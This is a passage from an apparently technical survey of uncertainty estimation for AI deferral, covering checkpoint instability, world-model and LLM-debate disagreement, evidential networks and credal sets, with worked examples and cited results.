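A network changes its mind about some inputs many times before training ends. Engineers routinely save copies of the network along the way, called checkpoints, and Rabanser uses them as a free ensemble. For a new input, let *aₜ* be 1 if checkpoint *t* predicts a different class from the final network and 0 if it predicts the same one. With *T* checkpoints, the instability score is

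*g* = Σ (*t*/*T*)ᵏ × *aₜ*.

The system rejects the input if *g* is above a threshold. When *k* is 0, every disagreement counts equally, so the score is the number of checkpoints that disagree with the final network. A larger *k* gives more weight to late disagreements. With ten checkpoints and a *k* of 2, an input scores 0.14 if checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 disagree with the final network, and 1.94 if checkpoints 7, 8 and 9 do. Rabanser found that values of *k* between 1 and 3 worked best. For numerical predictions, *aₜ* is the distance between the checkpoint's prediction and the final one.

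On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy on the remaining inputs was 84.6 percent after rejecting the fifth with the highest instability scores, compared with 82.1 percent after rejecting the fifth with the lowest top-class probability from the final network. On three other image datasets, the lead ranged from 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points. A ten-member deep ensemble did about as well as the checkpoints but needed ten training runs. When Rabanser computed the instability score inside each member of a deep ensemble and averaged the results, the averaged score usually did best, which suggests that disagreement between checkpoints and disagreement between separately trained networks partly complement each other. Separate runs can reach solutions far from the one that a single run's checkpoints cluster around.

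Ignorance is not the only cause of flipping, however. Rabanser points out that noisy labels also keep a network oscillating, because successive batches pull it in opposite directions. In one of his demonstrations, the score is high wherever two classes overlap, even though no expert who saw the same features could do better there. The score therefore behaves more like total uncertainty than like regret, which makes it more suitable for deciding when to abstain than for deciding whether an expert's opinion is worth her fee.

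### Disagreement along a forecast

A world model predicts what will happen if an agent takes certain actions, so that the agent can compare plans before acting. To look several steps ahead, the model feeds each predicted state back in as the starting point for the next prediction. With *M* models, the natural measure of disagreement after *h* steps is the ensemble variance of the predicted states:

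*Dₕ* = (1/*M*) × Σ ‖*zₕ*⁽ᵐ⁾ − *z̄ₕ*‖²,

where *zₕ*⁽ᵐ⁾ is model *m*'s prediction and *z̄ₕ* is the average. Small differences can compound. If one model expects a quantity to grow by 10 percent per step and another expects 20 percent, their predictions from a starting value of 1 differ by 0.1 after one step and by 0.88 after five. A planner could hand over control when *Dₕ* passes a limit, or plan only as far ahead as the models agree.

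Vakalis (2026) tested whether disagreement between models is greater on inputs where their errors are larger, in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*. Five PreJEPA predictors, trained from different random starting points, forecast the movements of a simulated running animal. When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, and so resembled the training data, inputs with more disagreement tended to have larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.678. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the inputs by disagreement gave the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated. When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. A follow-up experiment varied the starting situation and the planned actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from the training data.

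This result is awkward for deferral because a handover would be most useful in unfamiliar situations. The spread between predictions can even shrink as a forecast gets worse. Vakalis found that the predicted futures were closer together than the real ones and drifted toward the training data. She also cites work by Berger and colleagues in which ensemble disagreement fell over the course of a forecast while the physical error grew.

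One possible fix is to add a penalty for distance from the training data. Within the PreJEPA family, giving disagreement and distance equal weight improved the rank correlation by 0.024. But when Vakalis applied the same formula to two other types of world model, adding distance lowered the correlation from 0.776 to 0.756 for TD-MPC2 and from 0.417 to 0.388 for LeWorldModel. Distance alone did much worse. Disagreement alone was therefore the better choice for a new type of model, and it remained informative over test sets that mixed familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The study didn't compare disagreement with entropy or vote share, so it doesn't show whether a first-order score would have done as well.

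### Fragile majorities and changing minds

In a debate between language models, the agents answer a question, read one another's arguments, and answer again over several rounds before a majority vote. Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, define several measures of how unstable such a debate is. One of them, leave-one-out instability, asks how often the result would change if a single agent had been absent:

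*L* = (number of agents whose removal changes the majority answer) / *N*.

If five agents split 3–1–1 across three answers, removing any one of them leaves the winner in front, so leave-one-out instability, *L*, is 0. If they split 3–2, removing a member of the majority produces a 2–2 tie, so *L* can be as high as 0.6, depending on how the system breaks ties. Vote share is 60 percent in both cases. Entropy is higher for 3–1–1 (1.37 bits) than for 3–2 (0.97 bits) because it measures how scattered the votes are, not how close the runner-up came. Leave-one-out instability adds no information to the full tally, but it takes account of the runner-up's votes, which vote share ignores. With five agents and only two possible answers, it can only identify the 3–2 splits, which vote share already does.

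Two other measures follow the debate through time. The flip rate is the share of opportunities at which agents changed their answers from one round to the next:

*F* = (number of changes between consecutive rounds) / (*N*(*T* − 1)),

where *T* is the number of rounds. The belief revision rate is the share of agents whose final answer differs from their first. An agent that moves from X to Y and back again raises the flip rate but not the revision rate. Tang and colleagues also compute pairwise conflict, the share of pairs of agents that disagree, averaged over the rounds. A 3–2 split has six conflicting pairs out of ten.

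The debates ran for five rounds among five open-weight models and covered arithmetic, factual and common-sense questions. A system-level score averages normalized entropy, leave-one-out instability and an indicator of whether anyone dissented. On the arithmetic problems, it averaged 0.67 for wrong answers and 0.09 for right ones. In tests with the model Qwen, its correlation with accuracy on those problems was −0.82, compared with −0.70 for the measure based on flips and revisions and −0.68 for pairwise conflict. The measures that follow agents through the debate were therefore less informative than the system-level score. But because the results are for the combined score, which includes entropy, they can't show whether leave-one-out instability predicts accuracy better than entropy or vote share.

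How often an agent changes its answer can also affect how much its vote counts. In *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024) give five copies of one model different questions that depend on the same fact, then let them discuss the original question in pairs. If the discussion lasts *R* rounds and agent *j* changes its answer in *rⱼ* of them, its final vote has a weight proportional to *R* − *rⱼ* + 1. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the weighted votes.

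Suppose that after four rounds, three agents answer X and have each changed their answer three times, while two agents answer Y and have never changed theirs. The X voters get a weight of 2 each and the Y voters get 5 each, so Y wins with 62.5 percent of the weight. The weighting only reduces the entropy from 0.97 to 0.95 bits. In a close debate like this one, the weights affect which answer the system gives more than whether it answers.

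The procedure did better than semantic entropy, which samples several answers to one question, groups them by meaning and takes the entropy of the groups. Across five question sets, the procedure's AUROC was 0.833 with Claude-3-Sonnet and 0.713 with Llama-3-70B, compared with 0.792 and 0.694 for semantic entropy. These gains come from the whole procedure. Feng and colleagues found that both the varied questions and the discussion contributed, but those tests don't isolate the effect of the weights.

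There is also reason to doubt the weights, because an agent loses weight when it abandons a mistake for good reasons but keeps all of it when it repeats the mistake. Discussion is supposed to change the minds of agents that are wrong, and it often did. With Claude, it fully corrected 18 percent of the cases that began with errors and damaged 2.5 percent of those that began correctly. With Llama, the figures were 27 and 8.9 percent.

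### When the members share a mistake

All of these scores depend on the members making different mistakes. Suppose *p* is the true probability of "yes" for some input, *f* is the prediction of a randomly chosen member, and *f̄* is the mean prediction. Hoarau's split of the average squared distance, described earlier for observed frequencies, also holds for the true probability:

E[(*f* − *p*)²] = (*f̄* − *p*)² + E[(*f* − *f̄*)²].

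The first part is the squared bias, the error that remains however many members the engineer averages. The second is the variance. The split comes from writing *f* − *p* as (*f̄* − *p*) + (*f* − *f̄*), squaring it, and averaging over the members. The cross term disappears because the deviations from the mean average to zero.

Ensemble variance estimates only the variance component of the error and misses the bias. If half the members predict 0.5, half predict 0.7 and the truth is 0.1, the variance is 0.01 and the squared bias is 0.25. Training a hundred more members would estimate the variance more precisely but would not reveal the bias. Jiménez and colleagues find that the problem is general and that second-order methods capture none of the bias.

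The missing error also makes the input look more random than it is. The members' average label variance, usually treated as aleatoric, is 0.23, but the true label variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A system that estimated its regret from the spread would therefore value a fully informed expert at 0.01 instead of 0.25.

A deep ensemble can also miss part of the variance. Its members usually learn from the same examples, so their spread reflects the effect of different starting points but not of a different sample of data.

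Models shared errors in several of these experiments. Vakalis's five PreJEPA predictors used the same frozen image-processing network, and all of them underestimated how much the trained policy's actions would change the outcome. Comparing the predictors with the real simulator revealed this error, but comparing them with one another could not, because they all erred in the same direction.

Discussion can also spread a mistake. Feng and colleagues sampled 50 questions that the model could not answer. The agents converged on "I don't know" for 54 percent of them and failed to converge for 36 percent, so an open admission or disagreement usually revealed that the model didn't know. For the other 10 percent, or five questions, they agreed on a wrong answer. That is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but a rule that defers only on disagreement would not have deferred on any of the five.

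Tang and colleagues made the test harsher by altering agents to introduce subtle errors. With one altered agent out of five, accuracy on the arithmetic problems was 54.9 percent and the system-level uncertainty averaged 0.52. With three, accuracy fell to 9.4 percent but uncertainty rose only to 0.61. Once the faulty agents formed a majority, the uncertainty score was a poor measure of how much worse the answers had become.

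A deferral rule arguably only needs to rank inputs correctly by uncertainty. If the bias were the same for every input, all the scores would be too low, but the most uncertain tenth would still be the right tenth to hand over. The correlation of 0.678 near the training data shows that variance can rank errors well without measuring all of them. The ranking becomes unreliable when bias is large where variance is small, as can happen with misconceptions that the training data repeat.

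Another approach is to make the panel members less alike. Jiang replaced two of the five Qwen agents with Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from another developer. The mixed panel disagreed less often, on 49.2 percent of TruthfulQA questions instead of 54.3, but its disagreement was more informative. The AUROC of plain vote share rose from 0.798 to 0.881, above the 0.867 DiscoUQ had reached with the uniform panel. DiscoUQ's lead over vote share shrank to 0.023 on TruthfulQA and 0.012 on StrategyQA. The two panels' majority answers also differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that choosing more varied models can matter more than analysing their arguments.

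Examining unanimous answers more closely would be a more direct remedy. Jiang reports an AUROC of 0.59 for DiscoUQ on the unanimous StrategyQA questions, where vote share can only score 0.5. That advantage is hard to explain, since the method as described gives every unanimous question the same default ratings. Labelled examples are a more reliable way to find shared mistakes, because they allow the panel's answers to be compared with the correct ones rather than only with each other.

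### Do larger models disagree less?

Rabanser warns that networks with far more parameters than they need may converge on almost identical solutions, which would weaken disagreement as a signal. He suggests keeping more checkpoints, reshuffling the data or adding a few ensemble members, but he does not measure how disagreement changes with network size.

The debates give some indirect evidence. Tang and colleagues also ran panels of five copies of the same model, for five different models. On all three sets of questions, ranking the models by pairwise conflict reversed their ranking by accuracy. Qwen-3-8B was the most accurate and its copies disagreed least, while Gemma-3n was the least accurate and its copies disagreed most. Size did not explain the order, because Qwen-3-8B also disagreed less than the larger Mixtral-8x7B. The five models differ in much more than size, so comparing them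 can't isolate the effect of scale as well as training one design at several sizes would.

Falling disagreement is harmless if the models are right more often. It is a problem if, when they are wrong, they increasingly agree on the same wrong answer. The average level of disagreement cannot distinguish the two, and training can make them even harder to tell apart. Tang and colleagues rewarded agents for stability and agreement as well as for correct answers, which raised accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 68.4 to 92.3 percent and cut system-level uncertainty from 0.285 to 0.058. After such training, an engineer who wanted to use disagreement as a trigger would first have to count how many of the remaining errors the models still disagreed on.

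## Evidential networks: predicting how much evidence there is

An evidential network makes one prediction for each input, a distribution over class probabilities, whereas ensembles, checkpoints and debates all need several. Its designers intend the spread of that distribution to measure uncertainty as an ensemble's disagreement does, but with much less computation.

### From evidence to probabilities

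The network starts like an ordinary classifier and computes a raw score for each of the *K* classes. An activation function, such as the exponential, turns each score into a non-negative number *eₖ*, the evidence for class *k*. Adding 1 gives a parameter of a Dirichlet distribution:

*αₖ* = *eₖ* + 1.

Let *S* be the sum of these parameters. The predicted probability of class *k* is *αₖ*/*S*. The vacuity is *K*/*S*, the share of *S* that comes from the 1 added to each class's evidence. It is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as the evidence grows.

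Evidence works like a count of observations. Suppose someone begins by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After seeing one head and one tail, Bayes' rule gives her a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (2, 2). After 199 heads and 199 tails, the parameters are (200, 200).

| | *α* = (2, 2) | *α* = (200, 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
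| Total, *S* | 4 | 400 |
| Vacuity | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation of the probability | 0.22 | 0.025 |

If *m* is the predicted probability of a class, the variance of that probability is *m*(1 − *m*)/(*S* + 1). The numerator is the label variance, so the formula combines a first-order measure with the amount of evidence.

An evidential network of this kind cannot represent as much disagreement as there is in Case B, where half the models predict 1.0 and half predict 0.2, giving a variance of 0.16. Because every parameter is at least 1, a two-class network that predicts 0.6 must have an *S* of at least 2.5, which keeps the variance below 0.07. The network also cannot represent two separate groups of predictions.

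### The training loss

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced the best-known version in 2018. For each training example, let *yₖ* be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. As Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026) set it out in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, the loss is

Σ [(*yₖ* − *αₖ*/*S*)² + *αₖ*(*S* − *αₖ*)/(*S*²(*S* + 1))] + *λ* × KL(Dir(*α*) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)).

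The first term in the sum is the squared error of the mean prediction, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet. Together they equal the expected squared error of a set of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet. The last term is the regulariser, which penalises distance from the flat Dirichlet, the distribution that represents no evidence. It measures that distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The constant *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Other versions replace squared error with logarithmic loss.

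Engineers usually raise *λ* gradually, and training can fail badly if they don't. When Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki skipped this step on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to 1 percent, which is chance for 100 classes, and the average *S* grew to about ten million. Every class got the same probability and every input nearly the same tiny variance, so no threshold could separate good predictions from bad ones. The expected calibration error was still lower than in the successful run (0.0025 versus 0.075), because the network gave its predictions a probability of 1 percent and was right 1 percent of the time.

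Even when training succeeds, the results depend on the version of the network and the dataset. Among six versions tested on CIFAR-100, the one with an exponential activation had the largest share of wrong predictions with a confidence above 0.8, at 18.2 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for the best version. On a set of skin images, the exponential version had the smallest share.

### Using density to recognize unfamiliar inputs

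The loss applies only to training examples, so nothing in it controls how much evidence the network assigns to an input unlike any of them. Posterior networks, which Charpentier and colleagues proposed in 2020, address this by tying evidence to the density of the training data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, give the formula for the evidence:

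*eₖ* = *Nₖ* × *p*(*f*(*x*) | *k*).

Here *Nₖ* is the number of training examples in class *k*, *f*(*x*) is the network's internal summary of the input *x*, and *p* is an estimate of how densely the summaries of class *k* cluster around *f*(*x*). If a class has 500 examples and the density is 0.2, the class gets 100 units of evidence. Far from all the training data, the density is close to zero, so every *αₖ* and the vacuity are close to 1.

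This works only if the summaries of unfamiliar inputs differ from those of familiar ones. Shen and colleagues trained a posterior network with two-dimensional summaries so that they could plot them, and found that unfamiliar images fell in the same regions as familiar ones. The density there was high, so the network predicted plenty of evidence for the unfamiliar images.

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of network. A later version, NatPN, was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on detecting photographs of house numbers. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.178, far worse than chance, while the entropy of the Dirichlet itself, computed from the same outputs, had one of 0.670.

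### The deferral rule

The simplest rule is to defer when *K*/*S* exceeds a limit. With two classes and a limit of 0.1, the system defers when *S* is below 20, which means fewer than 18 units of evidence. It defers on the coin with parameters (2, 2) and answers for the coin with parameters (200, 200), much as a rule based on regret would.

Vacuity is still a crude proxy for regret, because it depends only on the total amount of evidence, not on which answer the evidence supports. Parameters of (5, 5) and (9, 1) both give a vacuity of 0.2. If each Dirichlet accurately describes what the system knows, an expert who knew the true probability would reduce the error rate by 0.12 in the first case but by only 0.0002 in the second, where she would almost never change the answer. The variance at least ranks the two cases correctly, at 0.023 and 0.008.

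All of this assumes that the amount of evidence means what it appears to mean. A series of theoretical papers argues that it doesn't.

### More evidence from the same coin

If a network has only one kind of input, a fair coin, then each of the symmetric parameter pairs (2, 2) and (200, 200) has the same loss for heads as for tails. The average loss of each pair over the training data therefore doesn't depend on the number of tosses.

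| *λ* | Loss for *α* = (2, 2) | Loss for *α* = (200, 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.501 |
| 0.01 | 0.601 | 0.524 |
| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.728 |

Whether training favours (200, 200) or (2, 2) depends on the *λ* that the engineer picked, not on the amount of training data. A small *λ* favours (200, 200) even if the data contain two tosses, and a larger one favours (2, 2) even if they contain two million.

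Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proved the general result for losses without a regulariser. Under squared or logarithmic loss, a spread-out prediction has a higher expected loss than its mean, so the best prediction puts all its weight on a single probability, whatever the sample size. Even after two tosses, the optimal network is certain of the coin's bias. A regulariser prevents this, but only by imposing an amount of spread that doesn't come from the data. Its penalty applies to every training example, so it grows with the data and keeps its influence, whereas a prior in ordinary Bayesian learning is counted only once and matters less as data accumulate.

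Their simulation fits this account less well than their argument does. With a *λ* of 1, the entropy of the predicted distribution fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000, as a good measure of ignorance should. Ordinary Bayesian updating would produce close to the same fall of 1.6 bits for each tenfold increase in tosses, so the simulation may have applied the penalty once to the whole dataset. Shen and colleagues also report errors in the proofs of two of the paper's three theorems, and say that one of those theorems, about small values of *λ*, no longer holds. The errors don't affect the result for losses without a regulariser.

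### Why outcomes are not enough

Some losses for ordinary forecasts, such as squared and logarithmic loss, are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes her expected loss only by reporting the probability she believes. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss does the same for second-order predictions, and concluded that none seems to.

Cases A and B show why. The system expects "yes" with a probability of 0.6 in both, so whatever the loss function, a report *R* has the same expected loss in both:

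0.6 × loss(*R*, "yes") + 0.4 × loss(*R*, "no").

If the honest report in case A, that the probability is certainly 0.6, uniquely minimizes this sum, then the same report also uniquely minimizes it in case B, where the report is false. Kyburg's averaging argument, which removed the spread from the decision, also removes it from the training signal. A loss that depended only on the mean would neither penalize nor favour an honest report of the spread.

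The underlying problem is that the network predicts a distribution over probabilities but is trained on outcomes. Outcomes are enough to learn a probability, because the network can match how often each outcome occurs among similar inputs. To learn a distribution over probabilities in the same way, it would need a sample of probabilities. Bengs and colleagues point out that no such sample can exist for a given input, because its true probability is one fixed number. They conclude that learning this distribution requires a Bayesian method that starts from a prior, which then influences how much uncertainty the system reports.

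Repeated labels can recover part of the missing information across a group of inputs. Suppose two people label each input independently. If every input has a 0.6 chance of "yes", both labels will be "yes" for 36 percent of inputs. If half the inputs have a 1.0 chance and half have a 0.2 chance, the average is still 0.6, but both labels will be "yes" for 52 percent of inputs. However, the standard evidential losses compare each prediction with one label at a time.

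### No unique answer, or a false certainty

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, show that the problem takes different forms depending on whether a method averages before or after computing the loss. Some methods average the probabilities and compute the loss of the mean. Parameters of (2, 2) and (200, 200) then have the same loss, so the optimum is not unique and the amount of evidence is arbitrary. Other methods, including Sensoy's, compute the loss of each possible set of probabilities and average those losses. Without a regulariser, one optimum is then a single point with no spread, as in the coin example.

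Both problems appeared in training. Jürgens and colleagues trained networks 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights. With the first kind of loss, the runs ended with widely different parameters. With the second kind, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Adding a regulariser made the runs more consistent and slowed the growth.

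They describe the regulariser as an uncertainty budget. Choosing *λ* fixes the total uncertainty that the network outputs over its training examples, and training only determines how that total is distributed among them. For an objective reference, they drew 100 fresh training sets from a known source, trained an ordinary network on each, and measured the spread of the 100 predictions. The evidential networks' intervals differed substantially from this reference, especially where there were no training data. The discrepancy remained at every value of *λ* they tried, from 0 to 0.5.

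### What the network learns instead

Shen and colleagues worked out the target exactly. They showed that several popular losses with different motivations are equivalent, and that a network trained on any of them aims for

*αₖ* = 1 + *ηₖ*(*x*)/*λ*,

where *ηₖ*(*x*) is the true probability of class *k* for input *x*. (The squared-error version has a fixed target too, but no simple formula for it.) The size of the dataset doesn't appear in this expression. The true probabilities add up to 1, so the total evidence is 1/*λ* for every familiar input. With a *λ* of 0.0001, the default in their experiments, the network aims to report 10,000 units of evidence about each input, whether it trained on a hundred examples or a million.

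This is a serious problem for deferral. At the target, *S* is the same for all familiar inputs, so vacuity is too, and a vacuity threshold cannot separate them. The variance differs between inputs, but it equals the label variance of the mean prediction divided by *S* + 1. Since *S* is constant, the two variances rank the inputs identically, and an ordinary classifier already provides the label variance. On familiar inputs, the variance from a perfectly trained evidential network would therefore be a second-order score that contains only first-order information.

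Real networks are trained on limited data and don't reach the target, so their scores may carry some further information. But Shen and colleagues' experiments agreed with the theory on the main point. As the number of training images increased, test accuracy rose while the average mutual information stayed almost constant.

The target also doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs, where these networks often do predict less evidence. Shen and colleagues therefore regard them as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, closely related to an existing method that trains a classifier to give familiar inputs a larger total score. In support, they replaced the usual loss with a simple squared error on the logarithms of the parameters, and detection was about as good, though such a detector doesn't estimate regret.

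### Is a ranking enough?

Jürgens and colleagues partly defend evidential networks. Many applications require only knowing which of two inputs is more uncertain, which may explain why these networks do well in practice despite the theoretical objections. For example, an operator who sends the most uncertain tenth of cases to a reviewer only needs to rank the cases by uncertainty.

The defence is weaker when the operator has to decide whether an expert is worth a fee of, say, 0.1. That decision requires an estimate of regret in the same units as the fee, which a quantity that changes with *λ* can't provide. The defence also doesn't help with familiar inputs if the network comes close to its target, because vacuity then no longer ranks those inputs, and the operator could have ranked them by variance anyway.

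A stronger reply is to train the network on an ensemble's probabilities instead of on outcomes. The ensemble produces several sets of probabilities for each input, a sample that outcomes can't provide. In distillation, engineers train the ensemble first and then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of those probabilities. The result about strictly proper losses doesn't apply because the network learns from probabilities.

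Shen and colleagues tried a version that distills 100 models, each trained on a different random 80 percent of the data, into a single network. The network's uncertainty shrank as the dataset grew, as it should. This approach no longer saves computation in training, but it still does in use, because only the single network has to run on new inputs. The network also learns the ensemble's errors, including any that all the members share.

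Distilled networks also detected their own errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 better than the other evidential networks did. In that test, Shen and colleagues scored inputs by total uncertainty, measured by predictive entropy or top-class probability. The improvement therefore shows that distillation gave better average predictions or first-order scores, not that the spread helped.

### Fitting the Dirichlet to an ensemble

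Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki skip the evidential network altogether. They train an ensemble of ordinary classifiers and, for each input, calculate the mean *μₖ* and variance *σₖ*² of the members' probabilities for each class. Rearranging the formula for the variance of a Dirichlet gives an estimate of the total:

*S* = *μₖ*(1 − *μₖ*)/*σₖ*² − 1.

They average this estimate over the classes and set *αₖ* = *μₖS*. If half of a large ensemble gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the other half gives it 0.6, *S* is 0.25/0.01 − 1 = 24 and the parameters are (12, 12). In Case B, *S* is 0.5 and the parameters are (0.3, 0.2). Parameters below 1 are possible because the method doesn't add 1. That Dirichlet has the right mean and variance, but its probability is concentrated near 0 and 1 instead of at 0.2 and 1.0.

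The system abstains when the variance of the fitted Dirichlet, summed over the classes, is above a threshold. With two classes, the fitted variance exactly equals the ensemble variance, so this is the same as the plain variance rule. With more classes, the two rules can differ because a single *S* has to fit the variances of all the classes.

The test used DermaMNIST, a set of 10,015 skin images in seven classes. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki compared an ensemble of 50 classifiers with two evidential networks, one trained with logarithmic loss and one with squared error and an exponential activation. For each method, they set a variance threshold on separate images so that about 10 percent of the answered cases were wrong, then applied it to 1,002 test images.

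| | Evidential, logarithmic | Evidential, exponential | Ensemble of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 76.1% | 75.2% | 79.7% |
| Images answered | 634 | 559 | 701 |
| Accuracy on answered images | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Errors on answered images | 55 | 48 | 71 |
| F1 score on answered images | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The ensemble answered the most images and had clearly the best F1 score, which here gives rare and common diagnoses equal weight. But its predictions were more accurate before any deferral, so the table doesn't show that its variance was better at ranking them by reliability. The ensemble answered 67 more images than the logarithmic network and made 16 more errors. By Chow's accounting, an operator who considers a deferral less than 0.24 times as bad as an error would have done better with the logarithmic network at these thresholds.

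The comparison also puts an ensemble of 50 models against a single model, and it includes no rule based on entropy or top-class probability. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gap. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki scored 50 ordinary classifiers individually on a medical dataset, with the same target error rate, and the share of cases each answered ranged from 56 to 69 percent. The two evidential networks answered 56 and 63 percent, and the ensemble answered 70 percent.

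## Credal sets: a range of probabilities instead of one

An ensemble normally gives each member the same weight, and a Dirichlet distribution gives a weight to every possible set of class probabilities. A credal set keeps the candidate distributions but drops the weights. In case B, it is the whole range from 0.2 to 1.0, regardless of how the models are split between the two ends.

### The case for dropping the weights

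Credal sets owe much of their current form to the philosopher Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). Levi held that a person who has no grounds for preferring one probability to another may suspend judgement between them, as she might between two rival theories. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) repeat a related argument that they credit to Walley, which resembles the earlier point about the two coins. A uniform distribution can represent either knowledge that the classes are equally common or complete ignorance about them. The credal set contains only the uniform distribution in the first case and every possible distribution in the second.

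A distribution over distributions can also separate these situations, but it requires a way to set the weights on the candidate distributions. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the argument that this takes more assumptions than sorting the candidates into plausible and implausible.

Giving every possibility equal weight is still an assumption, because the result depends on how the possibilities are described. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin. If she treats every possible chance of heads as equally likely, her probability for two heads in a row is one-third. If she treats every possible chance of *two heads* as equally likely, it is one-half. Both are attempts to represent ignorance about the same coin, but they lead to different bets. A credal set that contains every possible chance gives a range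 of 0 to 1 for two heads under either description.

A Bayesian can reply that ignorance this complete makes learning impossible. As Hofman and colleagues describe it, credal inference starts from a set of prior distributions and applies Bayes' rule to each. If the set contains every prior, some of the updated distributions still make heads nearly certain after 1,000 tails, because their priors favoured heads so strongly that the tosses hardly changed them. Learning anything requires leaving out the priors that evidence changes least, and deciding which ones to leave out is a judgement much like choosing weights.

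Bayesians also object that people have to act, and a range of probabilities may not be enough to determine what they should do. This is less of a problem for a system that can defer, because it can hand over the case while suspending judgement. But deferral has drawbacks too, and without weights on the probabilities in the range, it is hard to tell when deferring is worthwhile.

### From an ensemble to a set

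The simplest construction takes the lowest and highest probability that any ensemble member gives to each class:

lower*ₖ* = min over *m* of *pₖ*⁽ᵐ⁾ and upper*ₖ* = max over *m* of *pₖ*⁽ᵐ⁾.

The credal set contains every distribution whose class probabilities stay within these ranges and add up to 1. Suppose one model gives three classes the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and another gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The ranges are 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.4. The set includes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which no weighted average of the two models can produce.

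A stricter construction, the convex hull, admits only such weighted averages. Both constructions give the same range when there are two classes, but with more classes the looser one, which uses class-by-class ranges, is easier to compute and may work slightly better. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) tested both on telling CIFAR-10 photographs from photographs of house numbers. With five models, the AUROC was 0.966 for the class-by-class ranges and 0.960 for the convex hull; with 20 models, it was 0.974 and 0.972.

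In most ensembles, the members differ only in their random starting points. Wang, Faza and colleagues instead trained one member on the half of each batch with the largest errors, and the others on larger shares, up to the whole batch. The range of predictions therefore also reflects how much they would change if hard cases became more common. On telling CIFAR-10 from the similar CIFAR-100, a standard ensemble of 20 had an AUROC of 0.906. The new training raised it to 0.916, and turning the same members' predictions into credal sets raised it to 0.925. That last step also replaced mutual information with a different measure, so the credal sets may not account for all of the second increase.

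*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) builds a credal set from a single trained model. The method raises or lowers the model's raw score for one class, by the same amount for every input, until the likelihood of the training labels falls to a fraction *α* of its original value. The lowest and highest probabilities this produces are the ends of the range.

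A model that gives every input a 0.6 chance of "yes" because 60 of its 100 training labels were "yes" has a range of about 0.50 to 0.69 when *α* is 0.15. With 6,000 "yes" labels out of 10,000, the range is 0.59 to 0.61. The range therefore shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the evidence in an ideally trained evidential network. Raising *α* to 0.5 would narrow the first range to between 0.54 and 0.66, so the width also depends on a number the engineer picks.

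A limitation for deferral is that the method's range depends only on the original prediction. Adding a fixed amount to a raw score multiplies the odds of that class by a fixed factor. If the training data allow a factor of 2 in either direction, a prediction of 0.5 always becomes a range of 0.33 to 0.67, whether the data include thousands of similar inputs or none. A second-order score computed from the range therefore adds no information about the input beyond the prediction itself. The same is true of the variance of a perfectly trained evidential network on familiar inputs.

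### Measuring the width

To rank inputs, a system has to turn each input's credal set into a number. A popular choice is the entropy difference, which is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest.

The generalised Hartley measure looks at groups of classes instead. The lower probability of a group is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. In case B, "yes" has a lower probability of 0.2 and "no" has a lower probability of 0. The remaining 0.8 belongs to the pair, since the set leaves open how to divide it. In general, the mass *m*(*Q*) of a group *Q* is its lower probability minus the masses of all the smaller groups inside it. The measure is

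Σ *m*(*Q*) × log₂ |*Q*|, summed over all groups *Q*,

where |*Q*| is the number of classes in the group. Single classes contribute nothing because log₂ 1 is 0, and a pair counts once because log₂ 2 is 1. Case B therefore scores 0.8.

Maximum mean imprecision is the largest gap between the upper and lower probabilities of any group of classes. With two classes, it and the Hartley measure both equal the width of the probability range.

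| Range for "yes" | Entropy difference | Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entropy difference is a poor guide to when an AI should defer. As Wang and colleagues also point out, it gives a range of 0.5 to 1 the same score as complete ignorance. It also scores 0.9 to 1.0 higher than 0.3 to 0.7, although only the second range leaves unclear which answer is more likely.

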